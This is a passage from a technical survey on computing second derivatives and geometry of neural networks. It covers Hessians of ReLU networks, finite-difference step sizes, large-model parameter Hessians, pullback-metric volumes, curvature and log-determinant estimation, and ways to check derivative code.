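Optimizers often drop the sum because a matrix without negative eigenvalues gives safer steps. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, trained language models of up to 150 million parameters this way. Full Gauss–Newton reached a target loss in 54 steps, compared with 292 for SOAP, a strong existing optimizer. The network's bending may therefore matter little for training speed, though they didn't compare against the full Hessian. The bending can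 matter for regularization. Dauphin and colleagues penalized the size of the parameter gradient during training, which brings the Hessian into each update. Without the penalty, ImageNet classifiers with ReLU units and with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, both reached 76.8 percent accuracy. As the penalty strength increased to 0.1, the GELU network improved and the ReLU network got worse.

### Why exact differentiation fails for ReLU networks

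The second derivatives of a plain ReLU network are zero almost everywhere, so exact differentiation finds no bending. According to *Explaining Explanations* (2020), Hessian-based methods for finding interactions between input features therefore detect none in such networks. For such a network, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input reduces to the Gauss–Newton term, and *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) uses this to write it in closed form. The 512 backward passes that give a ResNet-18's Jacobian are then enough to compute the whole matrix, but it doesn't measure the network's own bending.

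Yet the function does bend. Take a single unit, relu(x), at x = 0.01, just to the right of its kink. A finite difference with a step of 0.05 compares the values at 0.06, 0.01 and −0.04:

(0.06 − 2 × 0.01 + 0) / 0.05² = 16

Other methods and settings give other answers:

| Method | Setting | Second derivative at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact differentiation | | 0 |
| Second difference of values | step 0.005 | 0 |
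| Second difference of values | step 0.02 | 25 |
| Second difference of values | step 0.05 | 16 |
| Second difference of values | step 1 | 0.99 |
| Central difference of gradients | step 0.05 | 10 |
| One-sided difference of gradients, to the right | step 0.05 | 0 |
| One-sided difference of gradients, to the left | step 0.05 | 20 |
| Softplus in place of ReLU | β = 10 | 2.5 |
| Softplus in place of ReLU | β = 100 | 19.7 |
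| Softplus in place of ReLU | β = 1,000 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian smoothing | width 0.05 | 7.8 |

The finite difference is zero for steps below 0.01, so none of these values approximates a correct value that a smaller step would give. The step and the formula are both part of the measure's definition. Two papers that report the curvature of the same ReLU network can be compared only if they used the same step and the same kind of difference.

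A theorem from Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, explains where the 16 comes from. They prove that the second difference of a smooth function's values is a weighted average of its second derivatives along the segment from x − hv to x + hv. The weights form a triangle, highest at x and falling to zero at both ends:

weight at distance t = (1 − |t|/h) / h

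The second derivative of a ReLU unit is best described as a spike at the kink with a total area of 1. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that this spike is well defined inside an integral. Here the kink is 0.01 away, so its weight is (1 − 0.2)/0.05 = 16. A central difference of gradients gives every point on the segment the same weight, 1/(2h) = 10.

The Softplus rows refer to a common workaround that uses Softplus in place of ReLU. Softplus is a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as its parameter β grows, and it can replace ReLU in a trained network without retraining. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) makes this substitution only during the analysis and then restores the ReLU units, while Cui, Yan and colleagues used Softplus from the start in the networks whose Hessians they penalized. Because the substitution smooths each unit separately, it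 is hard to tell how large a neighbourhood of the input the result describes.

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, smooth the network's output instead. They define the Hessian as that of the network averaged over Gaussian noise of width σ around the input. Averaging exact Hessians over noisy inputs would still give zero, so they use gradients:

1. Draw a noise vector δ and compute the gradient at x + δ.
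2. Multiply δ, as a column, by the gradient, as a row, and divide by σ².
3. Average the resulting matrices over many draws, and average the result with its transpose.

In n dimensions, the noise has length about σ√n, so setting σ = r/√n samples the network at a distance of about r from x. The paper gives r/√n as the variance, but it should be the standard deviation. In a test with two inputs, a network learned a function whose mixed second derivative was 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants around a point. Gaussian smoothing gave about the average, 2.5, for noise variances from roughly 0.003 to 1. Softplus matched 2.5 only in a narrow range of β. The Gaussian estimate becomes noisy for small σ because it is divided by σ². Subtracting the gradient at x from each sampled gradient would remove much of this noise without changing the estimate's average.

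Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues kept the ReLU units and measured the change in the loss gradient over a finite step, because attacks on a classifier also move the input by a finite amount. They computed all 3,072 eigenvalues of the loss's input Hessian at each of 100 test images, and only a few were large. The loss gradient had an average cosine of 0.43 with the most curved direction, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. Penalizing the change in the gradient along one high-curvature direction raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under attack from 0 to 36.3 percent, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 94.9 to 81.2 percent. Adversarial training gave 43.7 percent under attack and 79.4 percent on clean images. However, the change in the loss gradient over a finite step includes both the Gauss–Newton term and the kinks the step crosses, so it can fall without the network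 bending any less.

Smooth networks have a milder version of the problem. Dauphin and colleagues study a GELU unit with an adjustable sharpness β, whose second derivative is large only within about 1/β of zero. When β is large, the exact Hessian at a typical point misses a bend even a short distance away.

### Parameter Hessians at 100 billion parameters

The largest published second-derivative computations differentiate with respect to a model's parameters, not its inputs. Granziol and Juarev multiply the Hessian of the training loss by a vector v for models too large for one graphics card. Each card holds a share of the weights. The program adds εv to the weights in place, computes the gradient, subtracts 2εv, computes the gradient again, and divides the difference by 2ε. Each product takes two gradient evaluations and a few simple vector operations, and no card needs the full vector v.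 Using these products in the Lanczos method added less than 2 percent to the time.

This is a central difference of gradients, so it averages the Hessian evenly over the segment. Granziol and Juarev's triangular weights apply to second differences of the loss, which their program does not compute.

| Model | Graphics cards | Sequences of 1,024 tokens | Seconds per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B | 1 | 160 | 12.40 |
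| Qwen 0.6B | 8 | 160 | 2.16 |
| Qwen 32B | 8 | 64 | 9.36 |
| Qwen 32B | 16 | 72 | 5.20 |

The times are consistent with the number of operations required. At 6 operations per parameter per token, computing two gradients of the 32-billion-parameter model on 64 sequences takes 2.5 × 10^16 operations. Given the times, each card performs about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second.

Their error follows the rule given earlier for central differences, which suggests step sizes of 10^−3 to 10^−2 in 32-bit arithmetic, with errors of around 10^−5, and step sizes of around 0.1 in bfloat16, with errors of around 10^−2. These figures assume that the gradient and its higher derivatives are similar in size. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the large eigenvalues stood out only for step sizes between 10^−4 and 10^−3. At 10^−5 and 10^−2, they disappeared into what looked like the spectrum of a random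 matrix. The rule gives a starting point, but one still has to try several step sizes.

The largest model they ran was OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model, with 64-token sequences and ten Lanczos steps. Ten steps give at most ten estimated eigenvalues, so the plot shows roughly how far the spectrum extends but little about its shape. Their comparison table lists a scale of more than 10^12 parameters for their method, but they report no run of that size.

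Rounding may also have affected this run. A unit vector spread evenly over 120 billion weights has entries of about 3 × 10^−6, so a step of 10^−4 changes each weight by about 3 × 10^−10. Near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 1.9 × 10^−9 apart, so most of these changes would round to zero. Smaller weights would still change, so the program would measure the Hessian along a different direction from the intended one. In Pythia-160M, the change per weight is 27 times larger and mostly survives rounding. Granziol and Juarev saw no obvious signs of low precision in the large model's spectrum, but ten steps might be too few to show them.

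### Treating layers separately

A common way to shrink a parameter Hessian is to keep only the blocks for weights within the same layer and set the cross-layer blocks to zero. Granziol and Juarev tested this block-diagonal approximation with random vectors v. For each layer, they compared the layer's part of Hv with the same part computed after setting v to zero outside that layer. If the approximation were good, the relative error would be near 0 and the cosine near 1.

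| Model | Blocks | Relative error | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B, general text | 28 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, fine-tuned on code | 24 | 1.21 | 0.004 |

The Qwen result looks solid. Hv at one layer is the sum of the contributions from the layer's own block and the other 27 blocks. For random vectors these two parts are perpendicular on average, so the squares of the error and the cosine should add up to about 1, and they add up to 0.98. The figures imply that a block between two layers is on average about half as large as a layer's own block, but each layer has 27 of them, so together they contribute most of Hv.

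For DeepSeek Coder, the squares add up to 1.47. Exact products wouldn't give this total on average, but noise in the finite differences could explain it. Zeroing v outside one of 24 layers makes v about five times shorter, which shrinks the signal but not the rounding error. This result is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning strengthens the coupling between layers.

An approximation that gets Hv badly wrong can still improve the direction of a training step. In the experiments of Abreu and colleagues, a Gauss–Newton method that ignored all terms between layers reached the target loss in 78 steps, compared with 54 for the full version and 292 for SOAP. Abreu and colleagues also used a different matrix from Granziol and Juarev. *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) shows that in a two-layer ReLU network, the term that Gauss–Newton drops is nonzero only between layers. Part of the coupling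 that Granziol and Juarev measured may therefore be absent from the Gauss–Newton matrix.

For inputs, the equivalent shortcut would be to compute a separate Hessian for each token and ignore how tokens interact. The same test with random vectors would show how much error this introduces. The error is probably not small, because attention makes tokens interact.

### From parameters to inputs

The same algorithms work for inputs as for parameters, and the same rule gives the error of a finite difference. Rounding the step causes less trouble for inputs than for parameters, because a unit vector in a hidden state of width 4,096 has entries of about 1/64. The ReLU failure is worse for inputs. A ReLU network's output multiplies weights from different layers together, so its parameter Hessian has nonzero entries even where its input Hessian is zero.

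As with first derivatives, the main difference between parameters and inputs is that one parameter Hessian covers the whole dataset, while each input point has its own. When Granziol and Juarev used 30 times as much data for Pythia-160M, the spectrum of the parameter Hessian hardly changed. Averaging input Hessians would let opposite bends cancel. Ten Lanczos steps for one output of the 8-billion-parameter model take about 1.6 seconds per 1,024-token prompt, or 27 minutes for a thousand prompts. Doing the same for each of the 4,096 coordinates of the last hidden state would take 78 days.

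## Volumes, path lengths and curvature of the pullback metric

The measures so far describe a network at one input. The pullback metric G also assigns a length to every path through input space, a volume to every region and a curvature to every surface. Computing a path length takes only a few forward passes, but the full curvature at a single image has about 4 × 10^19 components.

### The length of a path

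When M is the identity, G gives a short step δ the length |Jδ|, which is how far the outputs move. Adding up the steps of a path therefore gives the ordinary length of the curve that the outputs trace. A program can estimate it without derivatives by running the network at N + 1 points along the path and adding the distances between successive outputs:

length ≈ |f(x_1) − f(x_0)| + … + |f(x_N) − f(x_(N−1))|

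A straight line is the shortest connection between two outputs, so this sum never exceeds the true length. In the first worked example, with f_1 = ½(x_1 + x_2)² and f_2 = ½(x_1 − x_2)², the straight path from (0, 1) to (2, 1) gives:

| Steps, N | Forward passes | Estimated length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.000 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.131 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.170 |
| Exact | | 4.183 |

Each doubling of N cuts the error roughly fourfold. The softmax Fisher matrix changes along the path, so the program first replaces each predicted probability p_i with 2√p_i. Straight-line distances between the resulting vectors then give the right lengths.

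### Shortest paths

To find the shortest path between two inputs, a program has to move all the points in between. Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015), in *Geodesics of learned representations*, do this by minimizing the energy, the sum of the squared distances between successive outputs. The squared length is at most N times the energy, and the two are equal when the outputs are evenly spaced. The gradient of the energy with respect to the point x_i is

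2J^T (2f(x_i) − f(x_(i−1)) − f(x_(i+1)))

so each point needs one forward and one backward pass per optimization step. With 100 points and 500 steps, that makes 100,000 passes, or about 150,000 forward-pass equivalents by JAX's threefold estimate for a value and its VJP. For the 1,024-token prompt, one such path would take about an hour and 40 minutes on the accelerator assumed earlier, compared with three minutes for an exact Jacobian. The points don't depend on one another within a step, so the program can at least run them in batches.

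Hénaff and Simoncelli used only nine movable images per path but 10,000 optimization steps. They tested whether VGG-16, an image classifier, turns simple movements of a picture into nearly straight lines in its features. If it does, the shortest path between a picture and a shifted copy should show the picture sliding across. Instead, the middle image looked like a double exposure for a shift of 8 pixels, a rotation of 4 degrees and an enlargement of 10 percent. After they replaced the network's max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, with a smoother average, they judged by eye that the paths looked close to the real movements.

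The optimizer can also lower a path's measured length by exploiting the gaps between points. In the worked example, f_2 can't be negative, and every continuous path from (0, 1) to (2, 1) must cross the line x_1 = x_2, where f_2 is zero. The shortest such path has length 4.12. But a sequence of separate points can jump across this line from one input to another with the same output, such as from (1, 2) to (2, 1), and so reach a length of 4 however many points it has. Measuring a finished path again with extra points between its steps is therefore worthwhile.

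If only the distance matters, the optimization may be unnecessary. The straight-line distance between the two outputs takes two forward passes to compute, and no path can be shorter. When the network has more input dimensions than output dimensions and J has full rank, small input steps can move the output in any direction, so over short distances some input path maps exactly onto the straight line. The optimization then only determines which inputs the path goes through.

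### Zero lengths and zero volumes

When inputs outnumber outputs, G has at least one zero eigenvalue, so its determinant, the product of the eigenvalues, is zero. Suppose the worked example has only its first output. At (2, 1), both rows of G are then (9, 9). Moving along (1, −1) doesn't change the output, so a path in that direction has zero length. Shortest paths are also no longer unique. Every path from (2, 1) to (3, 1) along which x_1 + x_2 never falls has length 3.5.

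*A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (2024) calls the paths of zero length null curves. All inputs on a null curve give the same output, and *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) uses this to trace such sets of inputs. But two inputs can have the same output without lying on a common null curve. With both outputs restored, for example, (2, 1) and (1, 2) give the same result even though every path between them has positive length.

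There are three common ways to get a usable volume or a unique path, and each answers a different question:

| Remedy | What the result measures | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict G to a slice with k dimensions | Stretching within the slice | The choice of slice |
| Add α to every eigenvalue | Output change plus α times input change | The value of α |
| Multiply only the nonzero eigenvalues | Stretching of the directions that affect the output | The cut-off for "zero" |

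A slice needs the least computation. If the columns of V are the k input directions that span the slice, k JVPs give JV, and the metric on the slice is the k × k matrix (JV)^T(JV). This matrix contains no information about directions outside the slice.

Adding α is equivalent to giving the network n extra outputs, which are the inputs multiplied by √α. For the 224-by-224 classifier with α = 10^−6, the zero eigenvalues alone would lower the logarithm of the determinant by about 2.1 million. Subtracting n log α removes this constant and leaves the sum of log(1 + λ_i/α), to which a zero eigenvalue contributes nothing. Hénaff and Simoncelli's method for paths corresponds to the limit of very small α, because it chooses the path that is shortest in pixel space among those that are shortest in feature space.

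If J has full rank, the product of the nonzero eigenvalues is the determinant of J J^T, an m × m matrix. The cut-off below which eigenvalues are treated as zero matters when some of them are tiny. With eigenvalues of 4 and 10^−6, the logarithm of the product is −12.4. If the program treats the second as zero, the result rises to 1.4, and the network appears to expand volumes at a point where it nearly flattens them.

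### Why small eigenvalues dominate the volume

The square root of the determinant of G is the factor by which the network magnifies a small volume. In the worked example at (2, 1), the eigenvalues are 18 and 2, so the factor is √36 = 6. In high dimensions, these factors can be too large or too small for a computer to represent, so people use the log-determinant, which is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues, and halve it to get the log-volume.

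The approximations that work for the trace fail here. An eigenvalue of 10^−6 barely changes the trace, but it adds −13.8 to the log-determinant. Take two made-up networks with 512 features:

| Eigenvalues of J J^T | Trace | Log-determinant |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 1 and 462 of 10^−6 | 50.0005 | −6,383 |
| 50 of 1 and 462 of 10^−4 | 50.046 | −4,255 |

The two networks' metrics have the same top 50 directions, and their traces differ by less than 0.1 percent. Neither a rank-50 approximation nor an ordinary trace estimate with a few hundred probes would show a difference between the networks.

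### Stochastic Lanczos quadrature

The log-determinant of a matrix A is the trace of its logarithm, the matrix with the same eigenvectors and the logarithms of the eigenvalues. Hutchinson's estimator therefore applies, provided that a program can compute v^T log(A) v without forming log(A). Ubaru, Chen and Saad, in *Fast Estimation of tr(F (A)) via Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature*, analyse a method that does so:

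1. Draw a vector of random signs and scale it to length 1.
2. Run k steps of the Lanczos method from this vector. This gives a k × k matrix T.
3. Find the eigenvalues θ_i of T and the first entry τ_i of each eigenvector. The sum of τ_i² log θ_i approximates v^T log(A) v.
4. Repeat for several random vectors, average the results and multiply by the side of A.

In the worked example, J J^T has 18 and 2 on its diagonal and a log-determinant of 3.584. After one Lanczos step, the method has only the average eigenvalue, 10, so it estimates the log-determinant as 2 log 10 = 4.605. The estimate is exact after two steps.

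Apart from rounding error, taking too few steps always gives too high a value, because the error formula for this kind of approximation contains an even-order derivative of the function, and the logarithm's even-order derivatives are all negative. The number of steps needed depends on the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. *On randomized trace estimates for indefinite matrices with an application to determinants* (Cortinovis and Kressner, 2020) proves a bound that grows roughly with the square root of the condition number. At a condition number of 10^12, the bound is several million steps. If an eigenvalue is exactly zero, its logarithm is infinite and the method doesn't apply.

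For matrices with many singular values near zero, Ubaru and colleagues recommend a variant that multiplies by J and J^T in turn. It works with the singular values of J directly, which avoids the precision lost by squaring them, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps.

The random vectors add a second error. In the first made-up network, if the eigenvectors are spread evenly over the outputs, an estimate of the log-determinant from a single random vector would typically be off by about 130, even with enough Lanczos steps. Averaging over 30 vectors reduces this error to about 24. That is small relative to −6,383, but it corresponds to a factor of about 160,000 in the volume, which could hide the difference between two inputs.

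The method also saves few passes for input Jacobians. In one test, Ubaru and colleagues used 30 probes with 50 steps each. Each step multiplies a vector by J J^T, which takes a backward and a forward pass, so the total is about 3,000 passes. Computing the exact Jacobian takes 512 passes for ResNet-18's features and 4,096 for the language model's last hidden state, and it gives every singular value.

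### How badly it can fail

Ameli, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Determinant Estimation under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws*, tested the method on neural networks. Their matrix is J J^T for derivatives with respect to the weights, with one row for each combination of training image and class. Its condition number exceeds 10^12. The table shows the log-determinant per image, averaged over five trained networks:

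| Network and data | Exact, 64-bit | Direct, 32-bit | Direct, 16-bit | Stochastic Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet9, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | −0.49 | 2.32 | 9.00 | 14.2 |
| ResNet9, 2,500 CIFAR-10 images | −4.48 | 0.43 | 7.89 | 13.9 |
| ResNet18, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | −15.5 | −12.1 | −6.32 | −0.66 |
| MobileNet, 2,500 MNIST images | −81.0 | −69.4 | −26.7 | −12.5 |

All the estimates are too high, as the error formula predicts for the last column. Even a direct computation in 16-bit arithmetic was more accurate than the random method. On a matrix with 500,000 rows, from a ResNet50 and all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the random method took 1.8 days and was 55 percent off. The direct computation used as the reference took 8.8 days, but it used 32-bit arithmetic, so its result probably has a noticeable error too.

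Ameli and colleagues get much better estimates by computing the log-determinant for a tenth of the images and extrapolating. On the ResNet50 matrix, this took an hour and a half and came within 0.02 percent of the direct result. But the method relies on the log-determinant following a regular trend as the dataset grows, and G at a single input has no such trend to extrapolate.

Adding α to every eigenvalue makes the problem much easier. Cortinovis and Kressner point out that low-rank methods work well for a matrix of low rank plus a multiple of the identity. With α = 10^−3 in the first made-up network, the 50 large eigenvalues contribute 345.4 to the sum of log(1 + λ_i/α), and the other 462 together contribute less than 0.5. *A Range-Deflated Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature Method for Large-Scale Log-Determinant Estimation* (Mbingui, Tambue and Karambal, 2026) combines the Lanczos approach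 with the idea behind Hutch++, treating the dominant directions separately. The method needs a positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue, which α supplies. However, the result barely depends on how far an eigenvalue lies below α.

### Volumes near decision boundaries

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues avoided estimators and computed volumes exactly. They wanted to test whether classifiers learn to magnify the regions near their decision boundaries, where the predicted class changes. They took the features in a hidden layer as the outputs, with M the identity:

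| Task | Inputs | Features | Is G degenerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on either side of a wavy line | 2 | 5, 20 or 250 | No |
| MNIST digits, one hidden layer | 784 | 2,000 | No |
| CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-34 | 3,072 | 512 | Yes |

For the two-input task, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues evaluated the volume factor on a grid of 1,600 points. For images, they evaluated it along straight lines between two images and in triangles between three. At each point, the volume factor still covers all the directions of G, not just those along the line or in the triangle.

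For ResNet-34, they multiplied the nonzero eigenvalues. They needed no cut-off because they had checked that J has full rank. They first replaced the network's ReLU units with the smooth GELU, then repeated the measurement with ReLU. With ReLU, G is constant within each linear region and the volume changes in jumps.

In all three tasks, the volume factor after training was largest near the decision boundaries. It also rose near boundaries where the network was wrong. Mixtures of three correctly classified images of the same class showed no clear rise, which is evidence against the rise occurring only because a half-and-half mixture of two photographs looks unlike the training data. Volumes were also larger on average for deliberately ambiguous digits than for clean ones. Among networks trained without labels, those trained with Barlow Twins showed the effect, but those trained with SimCLR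 did not clearly show it. Most of the evidence consists of plots for a few pairs and triples of images.

Large volume ratios also don't require much stretching in any one direction. If each of 512 stretching factors grows by 1 percent, the volume grows 163-fold. A peak at a boundary could therefore come from stretching in the direction that crosses the boundary or from slight stretching in hundreds of unrelated directions.

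Zavatone-Veth and colleagues limited rounding errors by summing the logarithms of the singular values of J instead of forming G. They used 64-bit arithmetic for the MNIST networks, but warn that with longer training the smallest eigenvalues can fall below its range, around 10^−320. They also warn that discarding tiny eigenvalues could hide the effect they were looking for.

Memory limited the measurements to ResNet-34, because ResNet-50 needed more than 80 GB for one image. The Jacobian itself, with 2,048 features and 3,072 inputs, takes only 25 MB, so storing it can't be the reason. The program probably ran all the backward passes at once. If so, computing the Jacobian a few rows at a time would let the larger networks fit in memory.

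### Inputs that vary in only a few ways

In some tasks, the possible inputs form a low-dimensional set, so G can be restricted to that set without losing anything of interest. In *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025) study recurrent networks, which update a state as they receive a signal. In typical neuroscience experiments, one or two numbers describe the whole signal, such as the angles of two stimuli that the network must remember. They prove that if k numbers describe the signal, the states the network can reach form a set of at most k + 1 dimensions, with time as the extra one.

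The metric on this set needs only k + 1 vectors. One is the state's current rate of change, which the simulation already computes. Each of the others describes how the state would differ if a different one of the k numbers changed slightly. These vectors start at zero, and the program updates each with one JVP per time step. For two stimuli, the metric is a 3 × 3 matrix, however many neurons the network has.

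Pellegrino and Chadwick used this metric to track a network that had to base a decision on one of two signals and ignore the other. Over time, the network compressed the differences due to the irrelevant signal. The approach works because the experimenter knows how the inputs vary. Pellegrino and Chadwick list navigation among the tasks where this variation has no short description, and it has none for photographs or ordinary text either.

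### The curvature of a slice

The Riemann tensor, which fully describes the intrinsic curvature of a metric, has n²(n² − 1)/12 independent components in n dimensions. For a 224-by-224 colour image, that is about 4.3 × 10^19 components, or 171 exabytes in 4-byte numbers. For n = 2, there is only one, and it is equivalent to the Gaussian curvature. A practical alternative is therefore to choose a two-dimensional slice of input space and compute the Gaussian curvature of the surface that the network maps it to.

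Let the slice consist of the inputs x + sv + tw for two directions v and w. Two JVPs give a = Jv and b = Jw. The second directional derivatives along v and w give two more output vectors, p and q. The one along v + w equals p + q + 2r, which gives r, the mixed derivative. The bending within the plane of a and b only reflects how the coordinates are drawn on the surface, so the program removes it. If p⊥, q⊥ and r⊥ are the parts of p, q and r perpendicular to that plane, then

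K = (p⊥ · q⊥ − |r⊥|²) / (|a|²|b|² − (a · b)²)

For an example, add a third output f_3 = x_1 to the two of the worked example. With only two outputs, the curvature was zero. At (2, 1), with v = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1):

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| a and b | (3, 1, 1) and (3, −1, 0) |
| Second derivatives along v, w and v + w | (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (4, 0, 0) |
| r | (1, −1, 0) |
| p⊥ · q⊥ and \|r⊥\|² | 0.348 and 0.087 |
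| \|a\|²\|b\|² − (a · b)² | 46 |
| K | 0.0057 |

Near this point, the surface curves as much as a sphere with a radius of 13.3. Three Taylor passes give all of these derivatives and take about as much arithmetic as nine forward passes, or 0.4 seconds for the 1,024-token prompt.

The Ricci scalar of a surface is 2K, or 0.011 here. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues' printed formula for a layer with two inputs gives 0.034, so it appears to contain an extra factor of 3. That factor wouldn't move the peaks in their curvature maps. They had already withdrawn an earlier set of maps because automatic differentiation had consistently overestimated the curvature. Both problems are reasons to test any curvature code first on a surface whose curvature is known.

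K generally differs from the sectional curvature, which is the curvature that the full metric assigns to the plane of v and w. A slice that is flat in input coordinates can bend within the space that G describes, just as the surface of a ball is curved although the space around it is flat. Suppose the example had a third input that affects only the third output, so that f_3 = x_1 + x_3. The slice with x_3 = 0 has the same outputs as before, so K is still 0.0057. But the Jacobian of the three-input network has full rank, so the three outputs serve as flat coordinates and every sectional curvature is zero.

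The same argument applies to most image models. When a network has more inputs than outputs and J has full rank, treating nearby inputs with the same output as one point gives a space with the same geometry as a piece of the output space. If M is the identity, this space is flat. If M is the softmax Fisher matrix, the vectors 2√p lie on a sphere of radius 2, so with three or more classes every sectional curvature is ¼. Both results hold whatever the network has learned.

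Sectional curvature is informative only when the outputs don't fill their space, as in the MNIST network with 784 inputs and 2,000 features. To compute it there, a program has to remove from p, q and r every part that lies in the Jacobian's column space, not just the parts along a and b. This requires either computing the full Jacobian or solving three least-squares problems with repeated JVPs and VJPs.

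## Checking an estimate and how far from the input it holds

A wrong derivative seldom stops a program. *From Inverse Problems to Adjoint Gradients* (2026) is a tutorial on computing gradients of physical simulations, and *From Inverse Problems to Adjoint Gradients* (2026) warns that an optimizer with a faulty gradient usually keeps improving, only more slowly. A measurement gives even less warning, because the program prints a number either way. Six checks find most errors. They are best run in this order, since each one relies on the ones before it:

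| Check | Symptom of a fault | Work, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare u·(Jv) with (J^T u)·v | They differ by more than rounding | 3 |
| 2. Compare u·(Hv) with v·(Hu) for a Hessian H | They differ by more than rounding | 8 |
| 3. Estimate Jv by finite differences with many step sizes | The estimates never settle, or settle on another value | 2 per step size |
| 4. Compute the length of Gv − λv for a claimed eigenvector | It is large compared with λ or with the gap to the next eigenvalue | 3 |
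| 5. Compare with the exact matrix on a small model | The final answer differs by more than the expected error | one per row of J |
| 6. Repeat with new probes and new inputs | Results vary as much as the differences of interest | the whole measurement again |

### Agreement between products

Both numbers in the first check equal u^T J v, but one comes from forward mode and the other from a backward pass. In the first worked example, J has rows (3, 3) and (1, −1). With u = (1, 2) and v = (1, 3), both numbers are 8. A program that failed to transpose J would get 6 for the second. In the two-layer example, the check would miss this mistake because the Jacobian is symmetric.

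A good choice for u is Jv itself. Both numbers are then the squared length of Jv, so cancellation can't bring them close to zero. *Building the Tangent and Adjoint codes of the Ocean General Circulation Model* (2007) used this choice on 1,000 time steps of a global ocean simulation, and the two numbers agreed to about 2.5 parts in 10^14. In 32-bit arithmetic, the best agreement to expect is about five or six digits. One pair of vectors is usually enough to expose a gross error, but more are easy to add. *Parametric Sensitivities of a Wind-driven Baroclinic Ocean Using Neural Surrogates* (2024) used 100 pairs to test trained networks that stand in for an ocean model.

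Agreement between forward and reverse mode doesn't prove that J is right, because both modes can give the same wrong derivative, as Hückelheim, Menon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding Automatic Differentiation Pitfalls*. A program that freezes the attention weights, as Golden's detached Jacobian does, would pass this check because both modes differentiate the same frozen network.

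The symmetry check tests second derivatives as the first check tests J. For example, the Hessian of f = x_1²x_2 at (2, 1) has rows (2, 4) and (4, 0). If a hand-written kernel returns the right gradient, (2x_1x_2, x_1²), but the library treats the saved x_1² as a constant when it differentiates again, the second row becomes (0, 0). With u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the faulty Hessian H gives uᵀHv = 4 and vᵀHu = 0, whereas the correct Hessian gives 4 for both.

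Metric-vector products should be symmetric too. When multiplying by the softmax Fisher matrix, a program that subtracts the plain average of Jv instead of the probability-weighted one would fail this check. With finite differences, the asymmetry also measures rounding error. In FishBack's low-rank approximation, Wang and colleagues build a 70 by 70 matrix that should be symmetric, and they symmetrize it before finding its eigenvectors. Random rounding errors contribute about equally to the part that symmetrizing removes and the part it leaves, so the size of the removed part would show, without any more passes, whether their very small finite-difference step was safe.

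### Sweeping the step size

Finite differences provide an independent check because they use only the network's outputs. Bending distorts the estimates of Jv when the step is too large, and rounding error distorts them when it is too small. For steps in between, the estimates should barely change with step size and should match the value from automatic differentiation.

*From Inverse Problems to Adjoint Gradients* also recommends looking at the remainder, the size of f(x + hv) − f(x) − hJv. If Jv is right, the remainder shrinks as h². If it is wrong, an error proportional to h is left over. The Swish unit at x = 2 shows the difference, with a true derivative of 1.0908 and a detached slope of 0.8808:

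| Step h | Central difference | Remainder with the true derivative | Remainder with the detached slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0905 | 2.2 × 10^−4 | 2.1 × 10^−2 |
| 0.01 | 1.0908 | 2.5 × 10^−6 | 2.1 × 10^−3 |
| 0.001 | 1.0908 | 2.5 × 10^−8 | 2.1 × 10^−4 |

The size of the disagreement can help identify its cause. A relative error of about 2 usually means a wrong sign. A small error that persists at every step size suggests that the derivative code differentiates a slightly different function from the one the program evaluates. In the tutorial, this happens when the backward code comes from another discretization of the same physics. In a language model, it could happen when the forward runs use a different attention kernel from the derivative code. A ReLU network is an exception to the h² rule because its remainder is zero, apart from rounding, until the step reaches a kink.

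Both major libraries, PyTorch and JAX, have a version of this check built in. The fast mode described in PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026) computes u^T J v once with a finite difference and once with a backward pass. JAX tests forward and reverse mode along a single random direction. PyTorch's default step of 10^−6 suits 64-bit inputs. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding alone would cause an error of around 6 percent by the rule given earlier, so a correct derivative could fail the check.

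A check along a random direction can also miss a small error. For Gaussian u and v, the typical size of u^T J v is the Frobenius norm of J, and an error E in J typically changes this product by the Frobenius norm of E. If a classifier has 150,528 equally influential inputs and the program doubles the derivative for one of them, the product changes by about 0.26 percent. A finite difference can reveal that change in 32-bit arithmetic but not in bfloat16.

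For a measure built from many products, the sweep over step sizes should also cover the final result. Granziol and Juarev found a fairly consistent parameter-Hessian spectrum for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model at steps from 10^−4 to 10^−3, the same range as for the smaller Pythia model. Both models belong to one family, so this is weak evidence that the range works for other models.

### Testing an eigenvector

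If v has length 1 and λ = v^T G v, the residual is the vector Gv − λv, with length ρ. Some true eigenvalue of G lies within ρ of λ. Netlib's *Transfer Residual Error to Backward Error*, part of an online guide to eigenvalue software, explains that λ and v are an exact eigenvalue and eigenvector of a slightly different matrix. The smallest change to G that makes them exact has size ρ.

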